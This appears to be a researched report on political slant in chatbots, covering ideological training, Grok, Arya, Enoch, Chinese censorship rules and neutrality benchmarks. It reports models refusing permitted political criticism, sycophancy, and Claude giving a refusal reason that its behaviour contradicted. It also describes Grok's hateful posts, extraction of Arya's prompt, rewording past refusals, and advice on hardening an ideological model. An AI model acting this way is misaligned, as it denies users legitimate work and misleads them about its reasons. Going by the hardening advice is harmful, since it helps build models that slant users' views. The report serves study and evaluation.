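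Assigned positions can also fade when models debate each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), Gemini, GPT and Qwen models drifted toward neutrality whichever side they were assigned, while a Grok model stayed strongly supportive. But *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) found that partisan personas sounded more clearly ideological when they replied to a counter-argument. That study scored single replies, so opposition may make a model's first response more clearly ideological but still weaken its position over a longer exchange.

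All of these positions came from prompts or from the assistants' ordinary training. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have fine-tuned a model toward an ideology and then had users with other views put pressure on it. Models that learned false facts from synthetic documents mostly held them through several turns of argument. That is encouraging for someone building an ideological model, but political values may behave differently.

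The closest case is Timoneda's comparison of two versions of Grok, which its developer, xAI, had presented as an alternative to progressive assistants. When Grok 3 took a position on abortion, it shifted toward the user's views, whether the user was liberal or conservative. Grok 4.3 shifted only toward conservatives. Both versions declined to take a position in most conversations, and the results don't show whether xAI intended the change. Still, they suggest that a slanted model can hold its position with users who disagree while remaining sycophantic toward users who agree, which would push the latter further in the same direction.

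A builder who wants a stable ideology should therefore also train the model not to defer to users. The tuning datasets described earlier consist mostly of single questions, which give the model little practice at disagreeing. With DPO, the builder could add conversations in which a user argues for a higher minimum wage, marking a reply that keeps the libertarian position as chosen and one that gives in as rejected. Some users should reveal only an identity, since a model that resists opinions may still defer to labels. Others should be libertarians who make bad arguments, or the model might simply learn to contradict people it disagrees with.

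The builder should also include training examples in which the user is right about a fact. If a user presents good evidence that a particular wage rise didn't reduce employment, the model should accept that evidence, but it can still argue that the state shouldn't set wages. Without such examples, training against sycophancy could produce a model that ignores evidence.

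## Organisations and states that have built models with a viewpoint

Most of the experiments so far used small models that the public never saw, but companies, political movements and the Chinese government have also shaped models that people use every day. These makers seldom publish their methods, so the evidence comes from their own descriptions, tests by outsiders and system prompts that became public.

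Their methods differ in how deeply they change the model. Rewriting the system prompt or restricting the sources the model searches leaves the weights unchanged. The methods that change the weights are, from shallowest to deepest, fine-tuning, continued pretraining on far more text, and full pretraining.

### What each level costs

DeepSeek gave an unusually complete breakdown of the training cost of V3, a model with 671 billion weights that anyone can download. In a technical report revised in February 2025, it counted the chip-hours used and priced them at $2 each. In September 2025 it published the same kind of figure for turning V3 into its reasoning model, R1. At the same hourly price, Ettinger and colleagues estimated that all the training for the largest Olmo 3 model cost about $2.75 million.

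| Level | Computing cost | What it paid for |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Close to zero | Writing and testing instructions |
| Post-training, including fine-tuning | $10,000 | Turning V3 into an ordinary assistant |
| Post-training, including fine-tuning | $294,000 | Turning V3 into R1 |
| Continued pretraining | $238,000 | Teaching V3 to handle long documents |
| Full pretraining | $5.3 million | Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens |

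These figures leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, and the leading companies spend far more on their largest models. But it takes much less training to change a viewpoint than to build an assistant. As a rule of thumb,

operations needed = 6 × weights × tokens

Synthetic document finetuning uses 20 million tokens for one claim. Training a model with 8 billion weights on those tokens once would take about 10¹⁸ operations. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so the training takes about 40 minutes and costs less than $2. Generating the documents costs about $80, so a small builder spends more on text than on training.

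### Grok's changing instructions

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. One was a video of a cat drinking water, according to the news report *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt in violation of its policies, and it began publishing Grok's prompts. An instruction about one subject can evidently affect answers about unrelated subjects. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* attributes an earlier incident, in February, to a changed prompt as well.

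Other changes were official. A May version of the prompt instructed Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authorities or media. In June, Grok told a user that the American right had been responsible for more political violence than the left since 2016. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Fortune (2025) reported that in early July xAI told Grok to assume media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. When the New York Times then asked about political violence, Grok blamed the left.

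The New York Times asked successive versions of Grok a larger set of political questions. By 11 July, Grok's answers to more than half of them had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but it still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the Times sees this as evidence that system prompts give only limited control over a model.

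When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day Grok named low fertility instead. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* attributes Grok's rightward shift to fine-tuning, but The Decoder attributes most of the changes to prompt edits. The speed of this change suggests a prompt edit, although xAI could have done a small amount of fine-tuning overnight.

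The worst episode began on the night of 7 July. For much of the next day, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that a software update had accidentally restored old instructions, which were live for 16 hours. One was to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* reproduces the apology, in which xAI wrote that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" and had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users.

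That is plausible, but it doesn't rule out the model's training as a partial cause. Post-training determines how far a model follows instructions, and a model trained differently might have refused to match a neo-Nazi's tone.

A week later xAI disclosed that when users asked the new Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the subject (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). Nobody had written this behaviour into the prompt. xAI fixed it with another instruction, telling Grok to base its answers on independent analysis rather than the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI", according to MediaPost's *After Antisemitic Responses, xAI Says Grok's Been Updated*. A model can therefore adopt its owner's views just from information about who the owner is.

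Musk had already announced a much deeper change in June 2025, when he wrote that xAI would use Grok to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then retrain on the result. Slocum and colleagues generated their documents for about $4 per million tokens. At that price, rewriting a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would cost about $24 million, roughly nine times as much as training the largest Olmo 3 model. xAI would pay less by running its own model, so the cost wouldn't rule the plan out.

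A model trained on the rewritten text might not reflect Musk's views, because the model that rewrote it would pass on its own leanings, and Musk had complained that Grok's were wrong. In October 2025 xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, which could supply part of that text. xAI has not shown that it trained any later version of Grok on rewritten text.

Later versions of Grok have not been consistently conservative. In the Brookings test from autumn 2025, Grok had moved clearly right on the Political Compass, but a Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". In a Washington Post test in June 2026, Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but more of its answers leaned left than right.

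### Conservative sources for an ordinary model

Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, tried a different shallow intervention. Its chatbot, Truth Search, runs on Perplexity's search assistant, and the main change Brookings could find was in the sources it cited. It drew on only a handful of conservative outlets, and the articles often had little to do with the question. When asked about public funding for broadcasters, it cited one article on public broadcasting and others on education, Congress and the Chinese Communist Party.

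Truth Search nevertheless scored left of centre on both axes of the Political Compass, and the Pew quiz classed it as "outsider left". The state-media articles that shifted models' answers in Li and colleagues' tests dealt directly with the dispute the models were asked about. An article about something else gives the model nothing on which to base a different answer, so it answers from its training.

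### Gab's Arya

Gab, a social network popular with the far right, advertises its chatbot Arya as built on Christian values and conservative principles. Gab's chief executive, Andrew Torba, has called Arya the only model that consistently lands in the right-wing quadrant of the Political Compass. According to FCAS, an organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, Gab has disclosed too little about the training for outsiders to know what produces that result. The base model and training data are unknown.

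Independent tests of Arya have produced sharply different results. In the Brookings test, which used Gab's own chat service, Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on both axes of the Political Compass. The Pew quiz put it in the most right-wing category, "faith and flag conservative". It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20. But when Brookings asked each of 80 questions three times, Arya's answers varied on 42.5% of the questions, and it sometimes scrambled the answer options into strings such as "agreeStrongly".

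The Washington Post's test, described in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026), had nearly the opposite result. Arya gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. The Post accessed the models through their APIs with its own system prompt, which asked for answers of at most 30 words and didn't mention politics.

The most likely explanation is that much of Arya's conservatism depends on Gab's system prompt, which the Post's prompt probably replaced. In 2024 users got Arya to print its instructions, which listed opinions it was to hold, such as that climate change is a scam. Gab may also have fine-tuned the model under that prompt, in which case the effects of the training might appear only when the prompt is present, as with the habits that Zhao and colleagues trained. Differences in the questions or the version of Arya could also have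 contributed. Brookings credits Gab with successful fine-tuning, but a test of the finished product can't separate the effects of fine-tuning from those of a prompt.

Arya's answers were much more uniform in a study of extremism. In *Radicalisation in Closed Loops*, Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) tested ten chatbots with conversations about antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Some simulated users were just encountering extremist ideas, some already held them, and some were moving toward action. The researchers rated 162 of Arya's 180 answers high-risk, compared with about one in 30 for the mainstream systems. Across all ten chatbots, the most common harm in the higher-risk answers was validating conspiracy theories, and direct incitement was less common.

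Dukić and colleagues conclude that the design of a system matters more than what users write. The size of the gap is consistent with this, but their users all raised extremist themes, so a model that agreed with everyone would also have scored badly. Researchers would have to test Arya with left-wing users as well to tell whether it is far-right or extremely sycophantic.

### Brighteon's Enoch

Mike Adams, who founded the alternative health site Natural News and the video platform Brighteon, offers a model called Enoch as a free download. Its maker has disclosed more than Gab has. The base is Mistral Nemo, an open model with 12 billion weights from the French company Mistral, according to the model card, *CWC Mistral Nemo 12B V2 q4 k m*, from Adams's non-profit, the Consumer Wellness Center. The training data came from over 100 million pages of science papers, books, articles and transcripts,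 which an algorithm selected. The stated aim was to overcome a "pro-pharma bias" in nearly all base models. The card doesn't use the name Enoch, but etemiz's *Mistral-Nemo-12B-CWC-Enoch-251014-GGUF* identifies the same file as Enoch.

The card describes the method as supervised fine-tuning, but training on that much text is closer to continued pretraining. In November 2025, Brighteon put the cost at about $2 million, plus two years of Adams's time. Computing can account for only a small part of that. If a page holds 500 tokens, 100 million pages come to 50 billion tokens. By the rule of thumb above, one pass would take about 2,500 chip-hours and cost $5,000, so ten passes would cost $50,000. The rest presumably went on collecting and sorting the text, equipment and failed attempts, but Brighteon has not itemised it.

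Enoch got its command of language from Mistral's pretraining and needed the extra documents only to change its views. Before the launch, Respectful Insolence's *A quack is launching his own AI chatbot in 2024* (2023) objected that millions of documents are not very many for building a chatbot. That would be a serious problem for a model trained from scratch, but it matters much less for Enoch.

No independent test of Enoch seems to exist, so it is unknown whether Brighteon changed the model's views deeply. The claim in the model card that Enoch outperforms far larger models comes only from Brighteon. Brighteon has also published a sample answer in which Enoch calls climate change a junk science hoax, but the question was "Explain in detail why climate change is a junk science hoax", so the answer shows only that Enoch will accept that premise. Testing whether it holds the view would require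 questions that don't assume it, such as why glaciers are shrinking or which crops a farmer should plant for the next 30 years.

Testing Enoch's medical answers matters more, because its main subject is health, its training covers disease and medicine, and Graham and colleagues' pseudoscience model rarely challenged dangerous plans. A user running Enoch offline on a phone may also have nothing else to consult.

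### Religious models

Small religious models are even harder to assess. Evangelical77's *BibleChat* is a downloadable "Christian Evangelical AI". Its description lists one dataset, a collection of Bible answers whose title refers to the website GotQuestions. The description is otherwise blank, with no base model, training method or test results.

GotQuestions argues for a young Earth, so BibleChat may be the closest existing equivalent to the religious school's assistant. But answers about scripture would teach a model little about ice cores or uranium, so it would probably still use standard geology when a question didn't mention the Bible.

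Gloo, a technology company for churches whose executive chair is the former Intel chief Pat Gelsinger, promotes AI aligned with Christian values. Its $110 million fund would pay for many full pretraining runs on the scale of DeepSeek-V3. A religious organisation could therefore afford to control every stage of training, if it could find enough suitable text.

### China's content rules

The Chinese government can bar companies from offering models that lack an approved viewpoint, so it doesn't need to build its own. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities.

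A technical standard from February 2024 turned these rules into tests, and a national standard based on it took effect in November 2025. Under the 2024 version, a developer has to check sources of training data and reject any in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. It then prepares three sets of questions to test the finished model:

| Questions | Minimum in the set | Required result |
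|---|---|---|
| General questions on 31 kinds of risk | 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At most 5% refused |

The last set includes questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions. The model has to give acceptable answers, which gives developers a strong reason to train those answers into the weights rather than rely only on a keyword filter.

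The rules cover services inside China, but companies often release the same weights worldwide. In January 2025 Promptfoo, a testing-software company, gave DeepSeek's R1 1,360 prompts on subjects sensitive in China. R1 refused about 85% of them, often with a stock nationalistic answer, although simple rewording got around many of the refusals. That September, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as American models did. The centre has an interest in promoting American models, but its finding is consistent with Promptfoo's.

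This viewpoint covers a narrow range of subjects. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek's V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments in 70% of its answers to American political questions in the Washington Post's test. Arguments for taxing the rich or abolishing the death penalty in the United States don't threaten the Chinese state, so DeepSeek has little reason to remove them to pass the release tests.

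A state can also influence models that its rules don't cover. Waight and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China isn't generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The Associated Press reports in *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) that the researchers found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots this way, and China's control of its own press seems to have been enough to influence the model.

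### Training the censorship out

In February 2025 Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 fine-tuned to answer questions that the original avoided. Human experts listed about 300 subjects that China censors. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier that recognises questions about them in many languages, then collected 40,000 prompts from its own customers' queries. It trained R1 on these prompts, paired with factual answers that included the reasoning. Perplexity described getting these answers as the hardest part.

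The company tested the new model on more than 1,000 examples, using human reviewers and other language models as judges. It reported that R1 1776 answered sensitive questions fully and scored about as well as R1 on mathematics and reasoning. In one of its examples, the models were asked how Taiwanese independence might affect Nvidia's share price. The original R1 stated Beijing's position, while R1 1776 analysed chip supplies and possible Chinese retaliation.

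A research group at Northeastern University later examined a smaller version of R1 1776 with 70 billion weights. At full precision, it answered questions on the censored subjects. But some refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions came back after the researchers compressed the model. Compression is a routine step that stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware.

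A plausible explanation is that fine-tuning changed many weights only slightly, and rounding erased some of the changes. If so, Perplexity had partly hidden the censorship without removing it. Anyone who tests a retrained model at full precision but then uses a compressed copy could miss the same problem. Enoch also comes in a compressed format, so it could lose some of its added views in the same way.

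### Criticism of leaders

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found that models built outside China are also more reluctant to criticise repressive governments than other governments. The board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten models from six companies in March 2026. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). The researchers sent every request in English from Australia, mostly to computers in the United States, and switched off the hosting companies' extra safety filters.

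Two of the seven requests asked for political criticism, in the form of a protest flyer and a satirical limerick. On average, the models refused 14% of these requests for the permissive places and 34% for the restrictive ones. The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
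| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Maverick, from Meta, had a slightly wider gap than DeepSeek-R1, so Chinese content rules can't explain the gap in every model. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast had a gap of zero, which shows that a developer can avoid it.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five of the flyers requested against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. When it refused to write a flyer against Turkey's president, its refusal cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". Its behaviour did not follow that rule, which is a reason not to rely on a model's own account of why it refused.

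The Oversight Board warns that models may be spreading censorship across borders, whether or not anyone intended it. The refusals might instead be meant to protect the user, since a Thai citizen can go to prison for insulting the king. Many refusals mentioned danger or local law, and the models refused to write protest flyers more often than limericks. But the models had no indication that the user was in Thailand, and a user there might prefer to judge the risk themselves.

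Taiwan fits neither explanation well. It has free speech and little danger for protesters, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of the requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 82.5% and 47.5% respectively. The models may treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject because they associate it with China, though the study can't show this.

The models' tendency to avoid criticising the restrictive governments did not reflect support for them. The board also asked for yes-or-no opinions, which the models refused to give 41% of the time for both groups. When they answered, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments. They were also less likely to say there were good reasons to join protests against the restrictive ones, but they usually cited the danger of protesting rather than the government's merits. A model can therefore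 avoid criticising a government but still answer unfavourably when asked for an opinion of it, so a test that asks only for opinions would miss the avoidance of criticism.

### Which interventions held

The edits to Grok's prompt worked within a day on the answers Musk had complained about, but they often had side effects that xAI had to correct with more edits. Choosing which sources Truth Search used barely changed its politics. Arya was reliably far-right with extremist users and usually conservative in quizzes, but its conservatism mostly disappeared when a newspaper supplied the prompt.

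The Chinese restrictions have persisted best when other organisations use the models. They remain in the weights when American companies run the models on their own computers, and 40,000 corrective examples did not fully remove them. This may be partly because China's rules affect the choice of training text, the example answers and the tests before release, so successive stages of training support the same restrictions, much as they supported good conduct in Tice and colleagues' models. How deeply the restrictions are embedded probably isn't the whole explanation, since DeepSeek's models are not consistently loyal to Beijing and rewording a question can get past their refusals.

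The movements have not shown that they can do the same. Enoch, which was trained on more additional text than any of their other models, would be easy to test because anyone can download it and replace the system prompt. A researcher could ask Enoch and the original Mistral Nemo the same neutrally phrased medical questions, without Brighteon's instructions, and compare the answers.

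## What neutrality could mean, and how the leading assistants score

The largest AI companies mostly say they want an assistant that takes no side. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction, and Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes training Claude to treat opposing views with equal depth. Whether they have succeeded depends on what counts as neutral. Several definitions are in use, and they lead to different answers when a user asks, for example, whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour.

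### Four simple definitions

The assistant could refuse to answer. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) rates refusal as fair, safe and clear, but not useful. The user learns nothing about wages. Refusal is neutral only if the assistant refuses both sides equally. An assistant that declines to argue for a wage rise but will argue against it has taken a side, and people can notice this only by comparing its responses to both requests. OpenAI counts refusing a political question without good reason as a form of bias.

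A second option is to give both sides equal space, with one paragraph for the rise and one against. Equal length is easy to check, but the paragraphs can still differ in quality, for example if the first cites research on poverty and the second offers only a slogan. Someone also has to decide how many sides there are, since some people want $20, some want each state to decide, and some want no minimum wage. Fisher and colleagues discuss a version that presents every reasonable viewpoint and acknowledge that people will disagree about which ones are reasonable.

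The assistant could instead follow expert consensus, but that would answer only part of the question. Economists can estimate how many workers would get a pay rise, and they broadly agree that a high enough minimum wage would reduce employment. However, they disagree about how many jobs would be lost at $15, and their expertise can't determine how many lost jobs a given pay rise is worth.

The fourth definition compares answers to mirrored requests. One user asks for an essay in favour of the rise and another asks for an essay against it, and the assistant is neutral if both essays are equally good. An advantage of this test is that nobody has to define the political centre. However, it covers only requests for an argument, which most users don't make. An assistant could write two equally good essays and still answer yes whenever a user asks whether the wage should rise.

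In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) rejects the idea that a neutral assistant shouldn't change anyone's mind. A developer could train a model to have no effect on how people intend to vote, but when people had good reasons to change their minds, the model would have to hide those reasons or argue against them.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray proposes showing an answer to people on each side of an issue and asking whether it fairly includes their perspective. He defines the neutral answer as the one with the highest approval among those that both sides approve of equally, a standard he calls maximum equal approval.

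*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) later made the definition precise. Let s₁(y) and s₂(y) be the two sides' approval of an answer y. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer has higher approval from one side without lower approval from the other. The neutral answer is the frontier answer with the smallest gap |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|.

Here are three possible answers to the minimum wage question, with invented approval figures:

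| Answer | Supporters of the rise | Opponents of the rise | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "This is a complex issue on which people disagree" | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| B: Detailed evidence on low pay, one sentence on lost jobs | 80% | 55% | 25 |
| C: The best case for each side | 70% | 66% | 4 |

Answer A is perfectly balanced, but most people on both sides dislike it. Both sides prefer C to A, so A isn't on the frontier. B and C are both on the frontier because supporters prefer B and opponents prefer C. C has the smaller gap, so it is the neutral answer.

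The rule can give odd results when there are only a few answers. If C had scored 50% with supporters and 56% with opponents, it would still be on the frontier and still win, with a gap of 6 points. Choosing it over B would lower approval among supporters by 30 points and raise it among opponents by one. A rule that maximised the lower of the two figures would choose B. Stray and colleagues also tried that rule on their data and found similar results.

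They collected the data by taking 200 questions on 20 American issues from Reddit, some neutral and some heavily slanted, and putting them to five models. GPT-5.4 also wrote answers from each side's perspective and a "balanced" answer, with a short paragraph for each side. In all, 7,434 Americans rated four answers each. The table shows their average approval on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Share of issues on the frontier |
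|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Grok is a real example of answer A. Its ordinary answers had the smallest gap between liberal and conservative approval of the five models, but they reached the frontier on only one issue in 20. The gap was small because liberals approved of Grok less than they approved of GPT-5.4, while conservatives approved of it no more.

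The balanced answer was the neutral one on 60% of issues. People's approval of answers written for their own side was about 0.75, and their approval of balanced answers was less than 10% lower on average. The drop was much larger on some issues, such as abortion, where it was 26% among conservatives. One participant objected to a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying there were "not two sides of this coin".

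The results also depend on the wording of the survey question. When people rated how fair an answer was, rather than whether they approved of it, the balanced answer scored at most 2% below the one written for their own side. Many people evidently recognise an answer as fair but would still rather read one that agrees with them, which is a problem for a company that wants to keep its customers.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

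Fisher and colleagues argue that no assistant can be completely neutral, because the idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not every political view shares. The midpoint between left and right isn't neutral either, because moderate views are political views too. In the forum thread *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?*, one commenter asks whether a model in the exact middle of a political compass would be neutral or just biased toward "neoliberal centrism". Saying nothing favours the side that is already stronger, which on the minimum wage means people who are happy with the current $7.25.

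They add that nobody could confirm that an assistant was neutral, because its answers have unpredictable consequences and its makers' intentions are hidden. There are also technical obstacles. People with their own views select the training data and rate the answers. A model's answers also vary at random, so a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular user a slanted answer.

But Fisher and colleagues don't conclude that developers should give up. They borrow a reply from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it. One is "uniform neutrality", which requires

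M(x | K) ≈ M(x | L)

where M is the model's answer to a question x, and K and L are what it knows about two different users. Researchers can measure how far an assistant falls short of this, as Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did by changing a user's description from liberal to conservative. Another approximation works across the whole market. If people can choose among many assistants with different leanings, the range can be balanced even if no single assistant is.

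The impossibility argument shows convincingly that no answer can be neutral in every sense at once. But we don't need a value-free theory of justice to notice that a court convicts one party's supporters more often on the same evidence, and we can compare assistants in the same way once we have chosen a measure. The harder problem is that the choice of measure is partly political. Someone who thinks the case for a higher minimum wage is overwhelming will see giving both sides equal space as a concession to opponents of the increase.

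### When one side has its facts wrong

All of these definitions work best for questions about values. If a user asked how old the Earth is, an assistant that gave each side equal space would spend half its answer on the view that it is 6,000 years old. Fisher and colleagues call this "both-sidesism", in which an assistant presents a less credible view as equally valid and misleads the user about the evidence.

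Maximum equal approval can fail here too. Suppose 95% of people who accept standard geology and 15% of young-Earth creationists approve of an accurate answer, while 45% of each group approve of a vague answer about differing beliefs. Both answers are on the frontier, and the rule selects the vague one. Stray and colleagues therefore limit their definition to value questions, such as whether to tax carbon, and exclude factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing.

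They also suggest that requiring approval from both sides would encourage accuracy, perhaps because each side would object to the other's false claims. That may work when the false claim is incidental to the dispute, such as a wrong figure for the current minimum wage, but it seems unlikely to work when people take a side because they believe the claim.

The usual solution is for the assistant to follow the evidence on facts and present several views on values. Anthropic's guidelines for Claude take roughly this approach, asking for factual accuracy on every topic and multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. On the minimum wage, Claude should report what studies have found about jobs without softening it for either side, then set out the competing views on whether the trade-off is worthwhile. An assistant that does this can still slant its answer through what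 it emphasizes.

The conflict also makes test results harder to interpret. If people on one side hold more false beliefs about a subject, they will like an accurate assistant less, and this will appear as a slant in a survey. A balanced assistant can still be wrong. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), the company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error.

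### The slant that people perceive

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall ran the largest test with human judges. They put 30 political questions to 24 models and had Americans compare the answers without telling them which model wrote each one. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 ratings from 10,007 people. Both Democrats and Republicans saw nearly all the models as biased toward Democratic views, and they rated Google's Gemini models the most neutral and OpenAI's the most slanted.

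According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Democrats also saw this slant, which makes it less likely that Republicans were simply objecting to answers they disliked. But people may perceive a slant that isn't in the text, or miss a one-sided choice of facts because they don't know what the model left out.

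### The companies' own tests

OpenAI tested its models on about 500 questions covering 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, from a heavily charged liberal one to a heavily charged conservative one. GPT-5 thinking, one of the models under test, graded the answers for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's view
- stating political opinions as its own
- covering one side more than another
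- refusing without good reason

On a bias scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored up to 0.138 and 0.107 respectively. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal questions led to more bias than charged conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that under 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That share is low partly because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 500 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 5% of the political ones.

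Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of mirrored requests on 150 topics. The tasks included essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers in each pair were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The share of even-handed pairs was 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic treats the top four as equivalent. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports scores for two newer models, 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6.

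The comparison wasn't fully equal. Anthropic tested the Claude models with their usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference.

When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, and their disagreements were greatest over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex, while Claude required comparable substance in both. In effect, the two graders applied different definitions of neutrality, so GPT-5 would sometimes accept an answer like A in the table of invented figures, which Claude would reject.

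### The Washington Post's questions

In June 2026 the Washington Post put political questions to six assistants and recorded whether each short answer gave left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The Decoder reports these shares of answers with left-leaning arguments only:

| Assistant | Left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% |
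| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

GPT-5.5 gave exclusively right-leaning arguments only once. It supported higher taxes on the wealthy and a single public health insurer. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. Claude gave both sides in 57% of its answers, and Gemini did so in 93%. When the Post asked whether the United States should conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour.

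Giving both sides can't be the right standard for every question, for example when one side is an argument for conquest. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights. A model that gave both sides on those questions would score better on the test but might be less accurate.

### Writing tasks before the Swedish election

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models before Sweden's September 2026 election. The study, led from Chalmers University of Technology, combined 107 policy proposals, mostly from Swedish voter guides, with 77 writing tasks, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. Each combination had neutral, positive and negative versions, which gave 24,717 prompts in Swedish per model and 148,302 in all.

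Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text from +2 (only supports the proposal) to −2 (only opposes it). Under neutral prompts, ChatGPT wrote mostly balanced text on 77 of the 107 proposals, compared with 43 for Gemini, 31 for Claude, 22 for Mistral, 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok. On 50 proposals, most of Grok's texts gave only supporting arguments.

No model mostly opposed any proposal, which may be due to the prompts. The paper's example of a neutral prompt asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is close to a request for support. Grok may have taken such requests more literally than ChatGPT did.

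A tendency to support whatever it is asked about can't explain all of Grok's results, however. Of the 77 texts Grok wrote on whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, 12 supported the idea, 25 were balanced, 37 opposed it and 3 were refusals. Grok's average score was −0.46, compared with +0.83 for the other five models. On requiring health and school staff to report undocumented migrants, Grok averaged +1.22 and the others −0.03. Grok was also more favourable than the others to deporting dual citizens, banning burqas in public and sending children to prison.

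In other tests too, Grok seems to be conservative on particular subjects rather than across the board. In the Post's test, it took an exclusively right-leaning position on transgender rights, which is also Elon Musk's public position, as The Decoder points out. In Stray and colleagues' study, conservatives liked Grok's answers better than liberals did on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy, while liberals liked them better on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income.

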